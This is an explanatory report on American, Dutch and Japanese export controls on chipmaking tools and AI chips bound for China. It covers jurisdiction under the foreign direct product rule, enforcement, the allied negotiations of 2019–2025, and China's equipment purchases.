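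An end-user control is only as effective as its list of names. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule expanding the Entity List to cover companies at least half-owned by listed ones, but suspended it two months later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company's legally separate subsidiary with a different name can fall outside the restriction, although a careful exporter would still want to know who will actually use the machine.

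### Americans at foreign companies

The limits on "US persons" apply even to items that are not subject to the EAR. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted their support for Chinese chipmaking, which includes shipping an item, arranging its shipment or servicing it. ASML told its American staff that month to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the rule meant.

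A year later BIS exempted Americans from the licence requirement if their employer is headquartered in the United States or a partner country and is not majority-owned by a Chinese company. This largely freed American engineers at ASML and Tokyo Electron from the restrictions. An American working for a Chinese toolmaker still needs a licence.

The exclusion covers only individuals. Cymer is an American company, so it is itself a US person and remains bound even when the tool it would support is entirely foreign. In December 2024 BIS updated the list of tools under these limits to match its new countrywide controls. For those tools, a US person without an exclusion needs a licence regardless of which Chinese factory is buying or what it plans to make.

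### The exemption for the Netherlands and Japan

BIS claimed jurisdiction over nearly every advanced tool, then waived the licence requirement for exports from 33 countries. The list includes the Netherlands, Germany and every other European Union member except Cyprus and Malta, as well as Japan and the United Kingdom. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two reasons. The governments concerned belong to multilateral export control regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which countries coordinate their lists of sensitive goods. They also "have the authority to control key SME [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] items of concern." BIS added that American security and foreign policy interests had informed its approach. That wording is broad, and it seems likely to include avoiding a fight with two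 governments whose help Washington wanted.

The stated reason refers only to a government's power to control exports, not to whether it has used that power. A country that is not on the list can escape the countrywide rule by adopting equivalent controls, but BIS counts controls as equivalent only if the country lists the same item and applies the same policy when it reviews licence applications. The Netherlands and Japan don't have to pass this test, so they would keep their exemption even if they approved a sale that BIS would have refused.

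The exemption depends on where the exporter is, so an ASML machine that is exempt when shipped from one country may not be exempt when shipped from another. The table applies the December 2024 rules to the example machine, assuming that it contains at least one ordinary chip and that no other American restriction applies.

| Transaction | American licence needed? |
|---|---|
| ASML ships an advanced immersion machine from the Netherlands to China | No |
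| An ASML subsidiary ships the same machine from Singapore | Yes, unless Singapore has equivalent controls |
| A Chinese-owned company ships it from the Netherlands | Yes |
| The Chinese buyer passes it to a different Chinese company | Yes |
| ASML ships an older immersion machine from the Netherlands to a Footnote 5 company | No |
| An ASML subsidiary ships the older machine from Singapore to a Footnote 5 company | Yes |

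Moving a machine from a warehouse to the factory it was always intended for doesn't count as a transfer, so a Chinese buyer can take delivery in stages. The exemption doesn't cover American-made spare parts, which are subject to the EAR for a different reason.

This arrangement lets Washington police smuggling through other countries while the Dutch and Japanese governments control direct exports. ChinaTalk argues that by letting the United States use the foreign direct product rule against such smuggling, the two governments have implicitly consented to some American jurisdiction abroad. That is fair, but letting Washington stop a smuggler in Singapore is a much smaller concession than letting it overrule a licence granted in The Hague. The MATCH Act would force the larger concession on countries that missed its deadline.

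### Why the rules reach Nvidia's chips

When a server company ships Nvidia's AI chips from Taiwan to a customer, the chips may never enter the United States. They still easily meet the criteria of the 2022 version of the foreign direct product rule, because American engineers design them with American software and TSMC makes them with American equipment.

American law reaches foreign-made chips on the same legal theory as tools, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave chips no exemption like the one for Dutch and Japanese machines. High-bandwidth memory shows the contrast best, because two of its three main makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. In December 2024, in the same document that exempted Dutch and Japanese tools, BIS extended the rule for advanced computing chips to memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of its area. All the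 high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded that limit. Licence applications to supply it to Chinese-headquartered companies face a presumption of denial, even if the memory is made in Korea and ships from there. A narrow exception covers some slower memory that goes to a packaging plant under close tracking.

BIS has since given foreign factories some of the work of enforcing the rules. A factory manager in Taiwan, for example, now has to apply American law when deciding whether to ship a Chinese customer's order. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out procedures for contract manufacturers and packaging companies to check what they are making and for whom. These companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS made this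 presumption harder to overcome for chips from designers that it has not approved or authorised, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

These rules work partly because of which companies they apply to. Nvidia is an American company and cannot ignore BIS. TSMC depends on American tools and earns most of its revenue from American customers, and Taiwan's government has not told it to disobey. When BIS widened the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September, although Huawei was one of its largest customers. ASML also needs American parts, but the Dutch government objects, and ASML makes a product that American chipmakers can't buy from anybody else.

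### What BIS can do to a company that disobeys

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes a deliberate violation a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For one unlicensed sale of the €60 million machine, the maximum civil penalty would be €120 million.

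BIS has enforced the foreign direct product rule with a civil penalty. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million foreign-made drives without licences. Seagate had kept selling to Huawei after its two main competitors stopped, apparently because it read the rule differently. But Seagate runs much of its business from California, so the case is weak evidence of how well the rule would work against a company whose home government is prepared to defend it.

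A denial order is much more severe than a fine. It bars anyone from supplying a company with items subject to the EAR. BIS imposed one on the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE in April 2018 for breaking an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American chips and software, and within about a month it announced that its main business had stopped. It recovered only after the US government agreed to lift the order in return for a $1 billion penalty and another $400 million held in escrow.

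A denial order against ASML would stop its EUV production by cutting off Cymer's parts, but it would also harm American chip companies, so the threat is hard to believe, at least over one or two disputed machines. BIS could more credibly fine ASML, refuse licences for American parts that go into machines for China, or pursue the managers who approved a sale. A fine would be easy to collect because ASML has Nasdaq-listed shares, thousands of employees in the United States and several American factories.

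American rules can also restrict maintenance of machines already in China. An exporter who services a machine knowing that it arrived there in violation of the EAR commits a separate violation. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified that a software key, the code that lets a customer use a program or machine, needs the same licence as the product it unlocks. If a factory buys a machine that is subject to the EAR and BIS later lists the factory, renewing the key can require a licence even though the original sale did not.

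Much of this power does not depend on imposing penalties. ChinaTalk found an ASML advertisement for an engineering job in China that required candidates to be legally authorised to use technology controlled under the EAR. A company that uses that much American technology in its daily work has good reason to follow American rules even without a threat. It is unknown whether ASML would still follow them if the Dutch government ordered it not to, and because of the exemption, BIS has not yet had to find out.

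The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has begun to threaten governments as well. In its November 2026 rule on AI chips, it warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter licence requirements and a lower status in the American control system. The people and companies involved could face Entity List designations and temporary export bans. The warning concerns chips, but BIS could in principle extend the same approach to chipmaking tools.

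### The sovereignty objection

In international law, a state can normally regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do abroad. A Dutch company that sells a Dutch-made machine from the Netherlands to a buyer in China fits neither category. The United States bases its claim on the American technology that went into the machine. Critics reply that technology has no nationality, and that a two-euro American chip doesn't give the United States authority over a lawful sale.

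A Dutch court has considered a related question. During the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, refused to deliver equipment to a French buyer, citing an American export ban. The District Court of The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. It decided that the parent's nationality, American security interests and effects inside the United States did not justify applying the ban to Sensor.

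The ruling shows that a European company could face a court order at home to do what American law forbids. ASML might not get the same result, since a sales contract can excuse the seller if it can't get a required licence, and a judge today might weigh the security arguments differently. The European Union also has legal instruments against foreign pressure, which could intensify the conflict.

European officials are making much the same objection today. According to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a report for a Taiwanese news service, the Dutch government has called the MATCH Act an unacceptable use of "long-arm jurisdiction", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies must negotiate export controls rather than impose them on each other.

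The United States replies that its rules regulate American technology, and that a foreign company accepts the conditions by choosing to use it. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the controlled tools either come directly from American technology or contain a critical component that could not exist without it. BIS also argues that it has kept the rules narrow by limiting them to particular tools, destinations and buyers. Its position is fairly strong under American law, because Congress authorised it to control reexports and transfers abroad.

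The argument about consent is persuasive for a company that licenses an American design or buys a Cymer laser, because the company knows the terms and could have refused them. It is much weaker for a chip that has passed through an American machine in somebody else's factory. The toolmaker may never have dealt with an American company, and BIS itself presumes that no alternative exists, which would leave the toolmaker no way to refuse.

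Other countries can use the same legal theory. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The measure also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. China suspended it a month later as part of a truce with the United States. ASML's machines contain rare-earth magnets, so the company could one day need permission from the Dutch, American and Chinese governments for the same shipment.

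### Designing out American parts

Rules based on American content give foreign companies a reason to use less of it. The strength of that incentive depends on the threshold. With a 25% threshold, the maker of the example machine has no reason to change anything, since the machine's controlled American content is 10%. A competitor at 28% could avoid the rule by replacing a few parts. With a threshold of zero, the first company would have to replace all €6 million of its controlled American parts, which is worth doing only if it expects to sell many machines that BIS would otherwise block.

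This happened with satellites after the United States put commercial ones under its arms export rules, which have no de minimis threshold, in 1999. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites it advertised as free of parts controlled under those rules, and China launched several on its own rockets. American component makers lost business, and Congress eventually allowed the government to move most commercial satellites back to the more flexible Commerce Department rules.

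The 2024 rule can apply to any chipmaking tool that contains a chip, so a toolmaker that replaces American parts gains very little unless it can also find chips made without American equipment. It would need a separate supply chain for even the most basic control chips. In the short run, the broadest version of the rule may therefore discourage toolmakers from replacing American parts.

The incentive to avoid American technology could grow over time. Every chip factory today depends on that technology, but Chinese toolmakers already have strong reasons to avoid it, and as they succeed, they could start to supply equipment made without it. The exemption reduces the pressure on Dutch and Japanese companies to look for alternatives, because American content in a machine shipped from their home countries usually creates no licensing obstacle. If Washington withdrew the exemption, any American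 part could lose them a sale, and it would be rational for ASML and Tokyo Electron to start planning machines without American parts, even if the work took ten years.

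## How did the Netherlands and Japan come to restrict their own firms?

When BIS exempted Dutch and Japanese tool exports from its licence requirement in December 2024, both governments had already been restricting some of those exports for more than a year. The Dutch government blocked exports of EUV machines to China in 2019. In 2023 it also began restricting the most advanced immersion DUV machines, and Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking tool. American officials had pressed for these steps, but no American rule then in force required either government to take them.

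### One EUV machine

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship its most advanced machine, worth about $150 million, to a customer in China. ASML never named the customer, but press reports identified it as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes how Washington responded, citing people familiar with the effort.

American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine to see whether the de minimis rule applied, but according to one of Reuters' sources, its American content fell short of the 25% threshold. The officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. Defence officials from the two countries met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and again in January 2019. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited the Netherlands that June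 and urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, the deputy national security adviser raised the matter again, and Rutte received a classified report on the possible consequences of China acquiring ASML's technology.

ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. Dutch officials would normally have considered a renewal within eight weeks, but they granted none. The intelligence report therefore can't have caused the licence to lapse, though it may be why the government did not renew it.

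The Dutch government could restrict ASML's exports of EUV machines without a new law. The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list already covered lithography machines using light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes EUV machines, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export them. The government also did not have to announce or defend a ban. Rutte's office declined to discuss an individual case, and the foreign ministry said only that such licences were a matter of sovereign discretion.

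In 2020 the Dutch defence ministry advised the foreign ministry to refuse all EUV licences for China and asked that "this unique technology be protected as much as possible", according to an internal memo that a Dutch newspaper later obtained through a freedom of information request (Euronews, 2023). According to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defence officials thought continued exports would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. In the same memo, they also recorded an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, which they called the Netherlands' most important security partner.

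The memo shows that part of the Dutch government had its own military concerns. But officials wrote it a year after the licence had lapsed and cited the American request as one of their reasons, so it is poor evidence that the Netherlands would have acted without being asked.

### Washington goes first

The American rules of October 2022 stopped Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from selling many of their tools to China, but left most foreign-made tools unrestricted. The Biden administration kept pressing its allies to restrict those tools themselves, according to the New York Times report *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2023).

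This was risky because Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken over the American companies' customers. They normally had little reason to try, since developing a rival to an American etching or deposition tool might cost billions of dollars and win only a small share of the market. With no American sellers in China, the investment would have been much more attractive, and the new tools could later have competed with American ones everywhere else. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American tools by itself, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

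CSIS gives two reasons why Washington went first anyway. Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and American officials wanted to show that they would not ask allies to bear costs that American companies were not bearing. Washington also did ASML and Nikon a small favour in December 2022, when the Commerce Department put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's most advanced lithography company, on the Entity List. The listing made it harder for a future competitor to buy foreign light sources and mirrors, and CSIS thought it had probably helped to win over the two governments.

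On 1 December, eight weeks after the American rules, the Dutch government sent parliament its own framework for judging exports of chip technology. The three governments reached their understanding eight weeks later.

### The understanding of January 2023

Dutch and Japanese officials met President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Washington on 27 January 2023. According to The Diplomat (2023), a White House spokesman confirmed that they had discussed "safety and security of emerging technologies" but would not say whether they had reached a deal on chip exports. Swanson, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the two governments had agreed to bar some shipments of advanced machines to China, including at least some DUV machines.

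None of the three governments published a text of the agreement. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because details remained open. CSIS's sources confirmed that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict advanced lithography machines and prevent their companies from selling China replacements for the American tools it could no longer buy. According to Allen and Goldston, Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee the next month that the agreement included no controls on named Chinese companies and no limits on what Dutch or Japanese engineers could do in China.

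CSIS inferred the rest from the technology and the law. It correctly predicted that the restrictions would start at immersion DUV machines, since the Dutch had already stopped EUV exports and the oldest machines were useless for advanced chips. It also suggested that the Dutch could rely on a European provision about weapons of mass destruction, which would have fitted the American emphasis on nuclear weapons research. The Dutch used a provision on public security instead.

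The main reason for secrecy was fear of Chinese retaliation. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* quotes China's ambassador in The Hague, who told a Dutch newspaper in March 2023 that "China won't just swallow this". Secrecy also let each government present its controls as its own decision. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) noted at the time that each country would draft its own measures instead of adopting the American regulations. But without a public text, nobody outside the three governments could later say whether a given sale broke the understanding, or whether Washington was asking for more than the others had promised.

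### The Dutch control list

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the new controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). She set out the three goals of the December framework: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, to avoid unwanted long-term dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. She also wrote that talks with unnamed "international partners" had shown that further national controls were necessary.

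Schreinemacher would have preferred to add the machines to the Wassenaar list, so that every member controlled them. But Wassenaar works by consensus, and she expected Russia, which is a member, to block the proposal. The government therefore drew up a national list as well.

The Dutch government gazette, Staatscourant, published that list on 30 June in *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), which took effect on 1 September. The regulation forbids anyone to export the listed items from the Netherlands without the minister's licence. The items were lithography machines, three kinds of tool for depositing thin layers, the membranes that keep dust off EUV masks, and equipment for making those membranes. Related software and technical knowledge also needed a licence.

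The Dutch regulation's lithography entry uses the Rayleigh criterion to calculate a machine's resolution. A machine that uses 193-nanometre light needs a licence if that resolution is 45 nanometres or less and it also meets an overlay test. The Wassenaar list has the same 45-nanometre limit but sets the factor k₁ at 0.35, which gives immersion machines a resolution of 50 nanometres and leaves them uncontrolled. The Dutch regulation lowers k₁ to 0.25, which brings immersion machines under control, at 36 nanometres, but not dry ones, at 52.

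Among immersion machines, only those with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less needed a licence, which in practice meant ASML's NXT:2000i and later models, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*. The ministry expected about 24 applications at first and 20 a year after that. ASML had forecast in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that the measures would have no material effect on its business.

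The regulation applies to exports to any country outside the European Union and does not mention China. But applicants must identify the final destination and the end user, so officials can tell a factory in Shanghai from one in Arizona. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and withdraw it for reasons of foreign and security policy.

The government soon used that last power. On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch authorities had partly revoked a licence to ship two of its newest immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The revocation affected a small number of customers in China. Schreinemacher's successor, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, was much more direct about the target than the regulation had been. On 5 February he wrote to parliament to defend recent licence refusals, saying that China was seeking foreign expertise, including Dutch expertise in lithography, "to promote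 self-sufficiency in its military-technical development" (quoted in The Japan Times, 2024).

In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its export licence requirement to immersion lithography machines with an overlay error above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres, through Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). These were the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, according to ABI Research's *Dutch Defense Minister Accuses China of Using Cyber Espionage*. The rule took effect the day after publication, and the ministry expected only about five applications a year after the initial nine.

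The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she acted for security reasons. But listing the machines also ended the American claim of jurisdiction over them under the zero de minimis threshold. The Dutch rule therefore extended the licence requirement to more sales and, for machines bound for advanced-node factories, moved the licensing decision from Washington to The Hague.

The next additions took effect on 1 April 2025, under Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). Most concerned the steps around lithography:

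- inspection systems that can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on a patterned wafer
- systems that measure overlay to within half a nanometre
- more kinds of deposition and cleaning equipment
- software that predicts and corrects how a DUV mask will print
- equipment that raises the hourly output of a listed immersion machine by 1% or more

The output item is aimed at upgrades, which can make a machine more useful long after its sale. According to Reuters, the trade ministry called the affected technologies "very limited" in number, and ASML expected no effect beyond the guidance it had already given in December, when the United States announced its large package.

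By then the Dutch controls had started to become European ones. In September 2025 the European Commission added many of the items on the Dutch list to the common EU list, and the Dutch government shortened its own list to match, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) explains. ASML's newer immersion machines have been on the EU list since 15 November 2025, while the older ones and nearly all the April 2025 additions remain only on the Dutch list. The change makes little practical difference to ASML, because Dutch officials decide on its applications either way. But the Dutch government can no longer drop the newer machines by amending its own regulation.

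### The Japanese control list

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published its draft rules on 31 March 2023, took public comments for a month and issued the final version on 23 May. The rules took effect on 23 July, six weeks before the Dutch ones.

Japan's legal mechanism is more technical than the Dutch one. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, first passed in 1949, requires a licence for listed goods under Article 48 and for listed technology under Article 25. A government order names broad categories, and an ordinance from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gives the exact specifications. METI changed only the ordinance, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, so Japan's parliament did not have to vote.

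Japan's list of 23 items covers more steps of chipmaking than the first Dutch list because Japanese companies make more kinds of tools. It includes machines for cleaning, etching, heat treatment, coating and inspecting masks, and immersion lithography. Nearly half of the items relate to depositing thin films, by DIGITIMES' count.

Like the Dutch regulation, the ordinance applies to every destination. Exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but each export to China needs an individual permit, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). METI's minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters, "We do not have one particular country in mind." Jiji, a Japanese news agency, wrote in its headline that the ministry had exports to China in mind, and the licensing procedure makes that easier to believe than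 Nishimura's denial.

Requiring an individual permit is much less restrictive than a ban. According to Allen and Goldston, Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan's trade ministry, METI, would not apply a presumption of denial to permit applications. American companies selling equivalent tools to Chinese chipmakers usually face that presumption.

Japan has since extended its controls. In September 2024 it listed certain scanning electron microscopes and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design that chipmakers are adopting for their newest chips. A month later, the leaders of the US House committee on China wrote to Japan's ambassador to demand "urgent action" on tool exports. In January 2025 METI announced it would add another 21 items, including more chipmaking tools. It also added 42 organisations to its end-user list, the register of foreign buyers it suspects of links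 to weapons of mass destruction.

### Two sets of powers

In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments both used existing laws to control items outside the Wassenaar list. Before they published their own lists, it was not obvious that either could do so. Swanson reported that the negotiators had faced questions about legal authority, and ASML thought the Dutch parliament would have to pass new legislation. Some analysts continued to doubt that the two governments had the power. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* states that they cannot control items outside the Wassenaar list, although both had done so.

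| | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Main legal basis | Strategic Goods Decree, under Article 9 of the EU dual-use regulation | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, Articles 25 and 48 |
| Permitted grounds | Public security, human rights | International peace and security |
| Who can add items | Trade minister, by regulation | METI, by ordinance |
| Duty to notify | European Commission and EU member states | None comparable |
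| Destinations covered | All outside the EU | All, with a simpler procedure for 42 |
| List of restricted buyers | None | Yes, for weapons of mass destruction |

Allen and Goldston reasonably conclude that a lack of authority cannot fully explain why the two countries took so long to follow the United States. The European provision the Dutch used had been in force since 2021, and the Japanese law is much older. Japan had also recently shown that METI could readily use its powers against a single country when the government wanted it to. In 2019 Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted partners and began to require individual licences for several chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed.

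Dutch and Japanese export control powers are weaker than American ones mainly outside their own borders. Neither country has anything like the US foreign direct product rule, and neither restricts its citizens from helping advanced chip factories abroad unless the work relates to weapons.

Their stated reasons also differ. Japan has consistently cited only the maintenance of international peace and security, which could justify almost any item on the list. Schreinemacher's letter to the Dutch parliament also listed technological leadership as a goal. European law allows national controls only for public security or human rights, and the regulation published that June does not mention leadership. Its explanatory note focuses on advanced weapons, but adds that uncontrolled exports could have other "significant" long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies, which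 is vague enough to include the economic goals.

### Why did they agree?

Both governments say they restricted their firms for security reasons. Dutch documents support this explanation better than Japanese ones do, because in the Netherlands both the 2020 defence advice and the ministers' statements are public. The Dutch intelligence service also reported in April 2023 that China posed the greatest threat to the country's economic security.

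The Dutch government licensed an EUV machine for China in 2018, although it later described such exports as a danger. It changed course after a year of American lobbying, and added more controls in 2023 only after the United States had acted. 9DASHLINE's *ASML, China, and Dutch national security interests* argues that the government did not clearly explain why it needed more controls in 2023, when it had been blocking EUV sales since 2019.

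The security argument may still have been sincere. The American intelligence report may have changed Rutte's view of the risk, or it may only have shown him how much the Americans cared. The report is classified, so the public record doesn't show which.

A second explanation is that the allies restricted their companies so that Washington would not do it itself. *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023), published by the Polish research institute OSW, argued that American restrictions already applied to ASML and Tokyo Electron because both used American technology. This overstates the reach of those restrictions at the time, because the 2022 foreign direct product rule did not cover most finished tools. The United States had even less leverage in 2019, since its own audit had found that it could not claim jurisdiction over the EUV machine. The Commerce Department was reportedly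 considering a lower threshold for American content by that November, months after the Dutch licence had lapsed.

The threat explains much more about what happened after October 2023. The Dutch listed the older immersion machines eleven months after BIS had claimed jurisdiction over them. According to press reports, American officials warned both allies in the summer of 2024 that the United States might use the foreign direct product rule against ASML and Tokyo Electron. The United States issued the rule in December but exempted both countries. The Dutch government announced its next additions on 15 January 2025, and METI followed on 17 January. The two governments are unlikely to have decided independently on such technical items within two days of each other, six weeks after the American rule. But the sequence would be the same if they had promised the additions earlier in return for the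 exemption, in which case the additions were part of a bargain as much as a response to a threat.

Japanese export control officials hardly needed an explicit American threat to know that one was possible, because Japan had angered the United States before. In 1987 American intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers, in breach of the Western embargo. Under pressure from the United States and other allies, Japan rewrote much of its export control law, including the act METI relied on in 2023.

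Evidence of inducements is thinner. The United States did make agreement easier by giving up American sales first, so that American rivals would not take the place of ASML and Tokyo Electron. This did not remove the worry about Chinese competitors, which Emily Benson of CSIS described to Swanson. Japan's trade minister promised more money for Rapidus, a state-backed company trying to make advanced chips with technology from IBM. But the money was Japanese, and no public evidence shows that Washington offered IBM's help in exchange for export controls. The exemption of December 2024 was a benefit, but it came almost two years after the original decision and so cannot explain it.

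The remaining explanation is that the two governments wanted to protect their companies' technology. The Dutch goal of keeping technological leadership suggests this, as does the defence ministry's wish to protect a "unique" technology. METI wrote in 2021 that Japan should remain "strategically essential and strategically independent" in the contest between the United States and China. *Managing dual use technology in an era of great power competition*, a case study of Dutch policy, concludes that the government worked increasingly well with ASML and served both its economic and security interests.

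The wish to protect technology explains some of what the governments did. The Dutch listed technical knowledge along with the machines, and in 2023 they also began to screen foreign investment in the chip industry. But it doesn't explain the choice of machines as well. American companies lead in deposition by a wide margin, yet deposition tools make up nearly half of Japan's first list. If METI had mainly wanted to guard Japan's technological lead, it would have had more reason to concentrate on tracks and cleaning tools, where Japanese firms dominate. A list heavy with deposition tools makes more sense as a promise not to fill orders that American firms could no longer take.

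The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, gave two of these explanations in January 2025. He told Bloomberg that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that the Netherlands and the United States were "aligned" on China (*Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025). Both statements fit the evidence. American pressure best explains when the Dutch acted, and their own view of the military risk helps to explain why pressure worked in 2019 and 2023, when Washington had no rule that could stop ASML's sales. For Japan this conclusion is more tentative, because it rests mostly on dates and on the contents of the list. Historians would need METI's internal advice to establish much more.

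Later disagreements show more clearly than the agreements how the Dutch respond when Washington asks for more than they think security requires. In April 2026 the chairman of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar, warned the secretary of state that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as early as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). The Dutch government still permits sales that many in Congress want to stop, and it is now lobbying against the MATCH Act. Congress would have had little reason to write the bill if the Dutch simply did what Washington asked.

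## Where have the three countries' controls differed, and what did China buy?

The American, Dutch and Japanese lists of tools that need a licence for China now largely match. But Dutch and Japanese companies are still allowed to supply China's most advanced factories with ordinary tools, spare parts and maintenance, while American companies usually are not. China has bought more foreign equipment than ever. ASML and Tokyo Electron did fill some orders that American companies had to turn down, which many in Congress link to the increase, but those orders explain only a small part of it.

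### The rules in December 2026

The fullest public comparison is congressional testimony by Chris McGuire, who worked on these controls in government and wants them stricter (McGuire 2025, in *Protecting the Foundation*). The table is based on his testimony, with the Dutch and Japanese details already described added.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that need a licence for all of China | More than three dozen types, with most applications refused | EUV (always refused), immersion DUV, and some deposition, cleaning and inspection tools | 23 types since 2023, plus later additions, with no presumption of denial |
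| Named Chinese companies | Entity List, which blocks nearly all American tools for advanced factories | No public list, but some limits on who can buy certain tools | A register for weapons of mass destruction, and some limits on who can buy certain tools |
| Servicing | American companies have stopped all support at advanced factories | Largely unrestricted | Largely unrestricted |
| Parts | Most Chinese toolmakers can't buy American parts | Licence only for parts specially designed for listed tools | Licence only for parts specially designed for listed tools |
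| What citizens may do | Licence needed to support advanced chipmaking, with an exemption for employees of most partner-country companies | No limit unless the work relates to weapons | No limit unless the work relates to weapons |

The main gaps seem to have remained open since McGuire testified in November 2025. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts' office complained in April about the same differences over servicing and named companies. In late November, Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the bill would stop ASML from servicing machines it had already sold to Chinese customers. That provision would be unnecessary if Dutch law already prevented such servicing.

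Older immersion DUV machines are the largest gap in the controls that all three countries share. The United States restricts them only for certain factories, and the Dutch government requires a licence but still grants one to many buyers. McGuire believes China could not make advanced chips without them.

US rules bar Applied Materials from selling even ordinary tools for making older chips to SMIC South, the Shanghai factory with China's largest seven-nanometre production line. The company's engineers can't help fix the tools the factory already has, either. Tokyo Electron can still sell the factory many ordinary tools and send technicians to maintain them, although Japan also stops advanced factories from buying some tools that other Chinese buyers can get.

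The rules on parts matter most to Chinese companies trying to build their own tools. Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems such as vacuum pumps and power generators. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from several suppliers, so a Chinese toolmaker that loses its American supplier can often switch to a Japanese one.

The American rules have gaps too. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), one of China's four largest chipmakers, was not on the Entity List when McGuire testified, although the limits on US persons applied to it. Several SMIC subsidiaries were on the list but had easier licensing terms than their parent.

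### Chinese spending since 2022

Buyers in China spent $49.6 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and $49.3 billion in 2025, according to the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ (2026)). They spent about $28 billion in 2022 and $37 billion in 2023, according to the same industry series. China's purchases rose by about three-quarters in the two years after the first broad American controls, then levelled off.

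The five largest toolmakers all came to depend much more on Chinese customers. The 2024 figures below are from TrendForce (2025), which cites congressional investigators. The earlier figures are approximate shares from the companies' annual reports.

| China's share of revenue | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Tokyo Electron | 28% | 24% | 44% |
| Applied Materials | 28% | 27% | 36% |
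| Lam Research | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| KLA | 29% | 27% | 41% |

The figures are for fiscal years, which end in different months. Tokyo Electron's ends in March, so its 2024 figure mostly covers sales made in 2023. In fiscal 2025, China's share fell back to 30–34% at the three American companies.

China's share of sales rose most steeply at ASML. It accounted for 46% of the company's machine sales by value in the third quarter of 2023, when the Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's newer immersion machines, and 49% in each of the first two quarters of 2024. In the first quarter of 2025, China provided 24% of ASML's revenue, and the company expects about 20% for 2026.

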